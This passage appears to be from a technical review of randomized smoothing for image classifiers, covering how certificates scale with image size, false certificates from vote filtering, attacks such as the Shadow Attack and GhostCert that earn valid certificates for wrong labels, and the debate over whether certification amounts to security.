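The required variance grows in proportion to the number of values, as it does for Gaussian noise. Dividing a Gaussian certificate's radius by √d therefore gives close to the best scaling with image size that smoothing can achieve.

The constant 800 makes the bound loose, though. For 4 steps per value on an ImageNet picture and a lead of 0.5, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 0.30, whereas Gaussian noise would need about 9. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant. The result of Kumar and colleagues closes most of this gap for independent noise, but for noise correlated across pixels, Blum and colleagues' theorem does not by itself rule out a useful certificate at this size.

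Smoothing did well on small images with small limits. Blum and colleagues trained a network for smoothing on CIFAR-10 and certified 62.6% of images against changes of 2 steps per value, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%. The training-free method of 2022 does about as well as their network. It certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5, which covers changes of 2.3 steps per value, although its classifier had extra training data.

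### Averaging pixels and discarding copies

Another experiment by Blum and colleagues suggests that image size alone does not explain the difficulty. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each per-value limit hardly changed. They read this as support for their formula, since the certified limit depended on σ/√d. The result also means that the largest images tolerated twice the noise, presumably because neighbouring pixels repeated the same information.

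They propose reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing, but leave this for later work. One simple way is to average a 224 by 224 picture over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, then smooth the resulting 32 by 32 picture. Changing each value in the original by at most one step changes each averaged value by at most one step, so a radius of 0.5 on the small picture covers changes of 2.3 steps per value in the original, compared with 0.33 without averaging. But the classifier then receives only the small picture. Noise of 0.5 on the small picture is also equivalent to noise of 3.5 on the full picture followed by averaging, so this method still uses the larger noise that the theorems require.

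Euclidean certificates are not affected in the same way. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, the Euclidean radius has a limit of about 5σ for images of any size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius shrinks as images grow, citing a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues that limits it to 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. But the typical length of this Gaussian noise is σ√d, so the two square roots cancel.

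Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that a system can produce false certificates if it discards noisy copies that look implausible or confuse the classifier and counts votes only among the rest. The reason for discarding them is that natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. Only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to that class, and the smoothing theorem has to be applied to that 9% rather than the 90%.

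Their smallest example has a single input value and σ = 1. The system keeps noisy copies below −1, which it labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all copies instead, 18.4% for label 0 and 13.6% for label 1, gives

½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

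which is exactly right.

The usual formula is safe if the copies that pass the filter form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Images with every pixel value between 0 and 1 form such a set, but a filter that accepted only those images would reject almost every noisy copy. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary filter, the surviving shares alone justify no radius.

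They applied this to AuditVotes, a published system that keeps a copy only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.9. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the usual formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%. A sound calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32.0%, and smoothing without any filter gave 39.2%. They searched 128 images and confirmed that the label changed inside the supposed radius for 12 of them. They also derive a second sound certificate, which uses a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread. With a filter designed to satisfy that limit, it certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2. The first method certified 725, and smoothing without a filter certified 948. So far, filtering has lost more certificates than it has gained, and none of this work enlarges the per-pixel limits.

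### Wrong answers with valid certificates

A valid certificate can cover a wrong answer, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that about a quarter of the certificates ordinary smoothing issued at radius 0.5 in its ImageNet tests were for wrong answers, even with no attacker involved.

An attacker can produce such certificates on purpose. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which doesn't try to keep the Euclidean length of the change small. It looks for a change that makes noisy copies of the picture fall in a wrong class, with penalties that keep the change inconspicuous:

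- one for differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the change is smooth,
- one for shifting the average level of any colour,
- one for changing red, green and blue by different amounts, so that the change mostly lightens or darkens parts of the picture.

The alteration looks like a soft shadow across the picture. In one ImageNet example, the classifier gave the altered picture a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, larger than the original picture's 0.13. In another, it labeled an altered picture of a black swan a hook.

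The first example is not typical of ImageNet. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

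Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false labels got larger radii on average across noise levels, but on ImageNet their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher levels. The attack may be more effective than these figures show, because on ImageNet it tried only ten wrong classes for each image.

These certificates are true, unlike the false ones that rounding can produce. The wrong label is stable within 0.24 of the altered picture, and Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate "technically correct". The two certificates also set a minimum size for the attacker's change. All pictures within 0.13 of the original have one label and all within 0.24 of the altered picture have another, so the two regions cannot overlap, and the attacker must have changed the picture by at least 0.37.

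In practice the changes are much longer. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.3, while the paper's own attack, GhostCert, needed only 4. GhostCert finds the parts of the picture that most influence the classifier, matches them to object outlines with a segmentation model, and changes only those parts. The certified radius was 0.40 for the original picture and 1.23 for the altered one.

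The GhostCert evaluation used 100 correctly classified ImageNet pictures for each defence and noise level, with changes of length 2 to 10. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused nearly 100% misclassification, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Against the diffusion-based *DensePure* at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the permitted length. *DensePure* was still the most resistant of the three defences tested.

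When GhostCert targeted a specific wrong class, the system often abstained instead. Against a single smoothed network at σ = 0.5, a change of length 2 caused abstention on 84% of images. Abstaining that often would make the system unusable, even though an abstention is not a false certificate.

It is still uncertain how visible the changes are. In a survey by Vo and colleagues, people judged GhostCert's pictures more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 58–74% of comparisons. Both pictures in each comparison were altered, so the survey does not show that people would overlook the changes. But even the smallest change Vo and colleagues tried was four times the radius of the headline ImageNet result.

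### Using certificates to find smaller attacks

A certificate marks out a region with no adversarial examples, so an attacker who can see the certificate can skip that region when searching for one. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on this idea.

1. Start at the original picture and move in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading classes. Step just beyond the certified radius, since nothing inside it can succeed. Repeat with the certificate at the new point.
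2. Once the label changes, compute the certificate of the wrong answer. Every picture inside that radius has the wrong label too, so move back towards the original by slightly less than the radius. Repeat to shorten the change.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median length of 0.83. PGD, the standard gradient attack, succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, and the new attack took 4.5 seconds per image compared with 51 for PGD. But the new attack succeeded on only 63% of ImageNet images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians include only successes, so part of the difference between them may come from the new attack failing on the harder images.

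The altered images these attacks produce lie outside the certified radius of the original, as the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's changes typically exceeded that radius by 56%, which gives an idea of how conservative the certificates are.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can reduce security, and advise defenders to release only the predicted class. Withholding the radius alone would not help, because anyone who knows the noise level σ and the vote shares can compute it. Secrecy helps even less with a training-free defence, because the diffusion model and classifier are public. An attacker can download both, guess σ and compute the certificates. Cullen and colleagues found that their attack still beat the others with only an estimate of σ. The usual standard for testing defences already assumes an attacker with full knowledge, who would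 learn nothing new from a published certificate.

### The argument that certification is not security

Cullen, Montague, Erfani and Rubinstein develop the wider argument in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). The critique of language-model attacks mentioned earlier is a different paper with the same short title. A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the input being certified is itself adversarial, the nearest differently labelled input may be the correctly labelled original.

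Their example classifier ignores its input and always gives one class an expected vote share of 0.75, so every input gets a valid certificate of radius 0.67σ, or 0.34 at σ = 0.5. They conclude that having a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked, and that only the absence of one gives a user reliable information.

A second argument is that attackers may not measure changes the way the defender does. A Euclidean certificate of radius r does not rule out attacks that change each of an input's d values by little more than r/√d, the same conversion that reduced 0.5 to a third of a brightness step. Rotating or shifting a picture can change it by a large Euclidean distance without altering its content. Adversarial patches can also fall outside the certified radius, and they need their own certificates.

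These researchers worry most about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, and they warn that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They reject the objection that partial protection is better than none, because false confidence can do more harm than the partial protection does good. When told that certificates are still a tool for specialists, they reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that others will rely on what the specialists build. The danger is plausible but unmeasured, since they offer no study of how users interpret certificates.

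### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates based on the length of a change, where "ℓp" refers to a family of length measures that includes Euclidean length. They state two theorems about what these certificates imply, one for test sets and one for individual inputs.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, provided that the true label never changes within the permitted distance. Only correct predictions count towards it, so a classifier that gives every input the same label has a certified accuracy of 10% at best when there are ten equally common classes. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert don't lower any published certified accuracy, because they change inputs by more than the stated radius.

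The second theorem concerns a system that answers only when it can certify the input it receives. If the certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the certificate also covers the original input, so the attacker has not changed the answer. *Position* claims that a certificate tells us less than this, although it accepts that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known. The answer may still be wrong if the classifier was wrong about the original input.

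Critics also object that real attackers do not limit themselves to changes that are small in Euclidean length. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical use. They doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to prove things about it. If a second network judged whether two pictures mean the same thing, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Researchers have adapted the existing methods to changes that are simple to describe, such as rotations, by limiting the angle instead of the change in pixels.

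Their defence gives little support to training-free smoothing, however. They argue that certification is mainly useful when training prepares the network for it, and that smoothing requires too much computation to run on every input in a deployed system. They prefer networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, which makes certification almost instant. They report progress for those networks at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, well below the 0.5 of the headline ImageNet result.

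### What the two sides dispute

Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both state that their attacks leave the certificates valid, and the theorems in *Position* are consistent with those of Mangal et al.

The two papers disagree somewhat about the threat model. Mangal and colleagues think small Euclidean changes are worth excluding even if attackers have other options. The position paper does not reject such certificates, but calls for research to turn to the changes that attackers would really make. Both papers acknowledge that certified defences have had little practical use so far.

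Most of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". A certificate means that if an attacker changed the picture by less than, say, 0.5, the answer is the same as for the original. Calling the answer "guaranteed" leaves out this condition and suggests that the answer is correct. The certificate doesn't show whether the condition holds, so someone has to know from the circumstances how far an attacker could have changed the picture. If a person inspects the pictures, it is reasonable to assume a limit on visible changes, though a change much larger than 0.5 can still look harmless. An attacker who uploads files to an automatic system faces no such limit, because nobody compares the file with an original.
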